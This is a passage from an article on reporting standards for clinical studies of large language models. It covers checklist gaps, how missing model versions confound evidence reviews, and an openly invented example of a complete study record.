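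CONSORT-AI's items on input data fit chatbot trials poorly. Under CONSORT-AI, reports should state the minimum requirements for input data, which 3 of 73 reports did, and how the trial handled poor-quality input, which none of 72 did. For an AI that reads scans, a team can set a minimum resolution in advance and count the images that fail. In a chatbot trial, participants often type the input themselves as the trial runs, so the team cannot screen it beforehand.

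Poor fit is only part of the explanation, because trials of conventional AI also rarely report how they handled poor input. Ko, Hwang and colleagues propose rewriting the items instead of removing them. A chatbot trial could state which languages it accepted, how long a message could be and which clinical facts it had to contain. It could also state what participants must not enter, such as names, and what happened when they did. If the researchers deliberately let participants write anything, the report should say so.

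A study can report the version inadequately because the team neglected the item, for example by not naming the dated snapshot it used, or because the item itself is too narrow. CONSORT-AI refers to the version of "the AI algorithm", as if there were only one. But a chatbot that looks up passages in a hospital's guidelines may combine a main model, a second model that finds the passages, a collection of documents and a system prompt. The main model's version does not identify this whole system. MI-CLAIM-GEN handles such systems better because it asks for each component.

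CONSORT-AI has no item on system prompts, settings or access route, so the 54 trial reports that gave no system prompt did not break any of its rules. Ko, Hwang and colleagues write that TRIPOD-LLM or MI-CLAIM-GEN already covers each of these facts. This slightly overstates their coverage, since neither checklist names system prompts and TRIPOD-LLM mentions the API only as an example. MI-CLEAR-LLM would be a better source of wording on system prompts and access for any extension of CONSORT-AI.

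### What the gaps do to evidence reviews

A systematic review of 31 studies of LLMs in tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment, found that structured prompts did better than simple ones. However, only 3 of the studies reported their settings fully, so the advantage may come from unreported differences between the studies rather than from the prompts.

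An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose ten studies use structured prompts and ten use simple ones, and the kind of prompt has no effect. An older model agrees with the tumour board in 70% of cases and a newer one in 85%. Researchers who write elaborate prompts also tend to use the newest model:

| | Studies with the older model (70%) | Studies with the newer model (85%) | Average agreement |
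|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompts | 2 | 8 | 82% |
| Simple prompts | 8 | 2 | 73% |

Structured prompts appear to be 9 points better, but if every paper reported its model version, the reviewers could compare studies that used the same version and would find no difference. Without the versions, they cannot separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model. The same problem can arise when papers don't report temperature, repeated runs, or prompt tuning on the test cases.

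Dates can partly make up for a missing version, because a reviewer can look up which models a product offered at the time. In the radiology audit, 68 of the 246 studies gave the exact version and 88 gave the date, so at least 90 (36.6%) gave neither. Excluding these studies would remove over a third of the evidence, and the remaining studies may differ from those excluded, for example by coming from more experienced teams.

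Reviewers can avoid much of the problem by relying on comparisons within studies. If a study sends the same cases to the same model with a structured and a simple prompt, the version and settings are the same for both prompts. The comparison can still be unfair if the researchers tuned only one prompt, so reviewers still need to know how the team developed them.

### A complete record for one study

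The record below is for an invented study that tests whether an LLM can find asthma in discharge summaries. The provider, model and all figures are also invented.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Test cases | 300 discharge summaries from one hospital, all from 2025; 60 record asthma. Two doctors labelled each one and a third settled disagreements |
| Model | Larch 3, snapshot larch-3-2026-03-10. The API returned this name with every answer. Training data end in October 2025 |
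| Access | Provider's own API, European servers, no intermediary. One request per summary, with no earlier exchanges |
| Dates | 22 to 24 June 2026, one run each day, 9:00 to 11:00 Central European Summer Time |
| Settings | Reasoning effort "low" (median 140 reasoning tokens, none in 3% of requests). Output limit 500 tokens. Web search and other tools off. The model does not accept a temperature or seed |
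| System prompt | "You label hospital discharge summaries for a research study." |
| Prompt development | Two doctors and a data scientist wrote six wordings between 1 and 12 June and tested them on 100 other summaries. The scores were 79%, 80%, 81%, 83%, 84% and 86%. They chose the last. Appendix A prints all six |
| Separation of data | No patient is in both sets. The prompt writers had not read the test summaries, which have never been online |
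| Freeze | The team fixed the prompt, scoring script and analysis plan on 19 June and registered them publicly |
| Scoring | A script accepts "present" or "absent", ignoring capitals. Any other answer counts as wrong (2 of 900) |
| Results | 246, 249 and 246 of 300 correct in the three runs. Average accuracy 82.3% (95% interval 78% to 87%), sensitivity 75.6%, specificity 84.0%. The answer changed between runs for 12 summaries |
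| Other wordings | After the main analysis, the team ran the other five wordings once each on the test set. They scored 78% to 83% |
| Control cases | The 100 development summaries, twice on 22 June and once on 24 June. Three answers differed between the first two runs, and four between the first run and the last |
| Unknown | The provider's safety filters and server software. Its changelog lists no change to this snapshot in June |
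| Availability | Code, prompts and scoring script are public. The summaries and answers contain patient data, so the hospital shares them only under an agreement. The provider may retire the snapshot from 10 March 2027 |

The final prompt was:

> Read the discharge summary below. Answer "present" if it records asthma that a doctor has treated in the past two years. Otherwise answer "absent". Answer with one word.
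>
> Summary: {text of the summary}
>
> Answer:

The record lets a reader check things that an accuracy of 82.3% alone would not show. The chosen prompt scored 86% on the development cases and nearly 4 points less on the test cases, a drop that could be due to luck in choosing the best of six. The scores of the other wordings suggest that the result does not depend much on the chosen one. The control cases show no sign of a change during the three days. A reader can also object to the two-year rule for asthma, a medical choice that appears only in the prompt.

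Most of the entries take little work if the team archives its requests and the model's answers during the study. Reconstructing them a year later for a journal reviewer is much harder and may be impossible.

### Objections to full disclosure

The guidelines allow for details that researchers do not know, such as a chat product's hidden system prompt. The 2025 MI-CLEAR-LLM asks for such features "when known", and TRIPOD-LLM lets authors state that the developer has not provided the information. Writing "unknown" is useful because it tells readers that part of the configuration was outside the researchers' control. Researchers can also save a copy of any system prompt the provider publishes.

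Commercial secrecy is a harder objection to answer. A company that sells a clinical chatbot may regard its system prompt as part of the product, and a competitor could copy the prompt if it were published. The guidelines mostly allow authors to withhold material if they say so openly. REFINE asks authors to give their reason for withholding it, and CONSORT-AI asks them to state any restrictions on access.

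A company that does not publish its prompt could still show it to the journal's reviewers in confidence, give the product a version number that changes whenever the prompt does, and publish a checksum so that an auditor could later confirm which prompt the trial used. It could also let independent researchers test the product on their own cases. If it does none of these, the trial is evidence about one product on certain dates. It provides little support for claims about why the product worked, and none for claims about a similar chatbot with another prompt.

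Word limits are a weaker objection. Park and colleagues recommend putting long prompts, earlier versions and scripts in supplementary files. The main text of the asthma study would need only a sentence or two:

> We sent 300 discharge summaries to larch-3-2026-03-10 through the provider's API, three times each, from 22 to 24 June 2026, with low reasoning effort. We chose the prompt using 100 other summaries. The supplement lists every wording we tried and its score.

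The complaint that the forms take a lot of work is fairer. A trial team that follows the advice to combine CONSORT-AI and REFINE has 14 AI items and 44 others to fill in, on top of the ordinary CONSORT checklist. The REFINE group did not test its checklist with outside users before releasing it, whereas the CHART group had outside researchers apply a draft to published studies. Journals could reduce the burden by first insisting on the facts that nobody can recover later, such as the model snapshot, exact prompts, settings and dates, and treating the rest as desirable.

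The most fundamental objection to disclosure is that it cannot guarantee repeatability for hosted models, because a complete record does not make a retired model available again. Readers can still use the record to check the scoring, send the same prompt to a newer model and work out why two results disagree. Reese and colleagues named both of their GPT-4 snapshots, which makes disagreements easier to explain. Shi and colleagues labelled their GPT-4 versions only by month, so the cause of the changes they found remains unknown.
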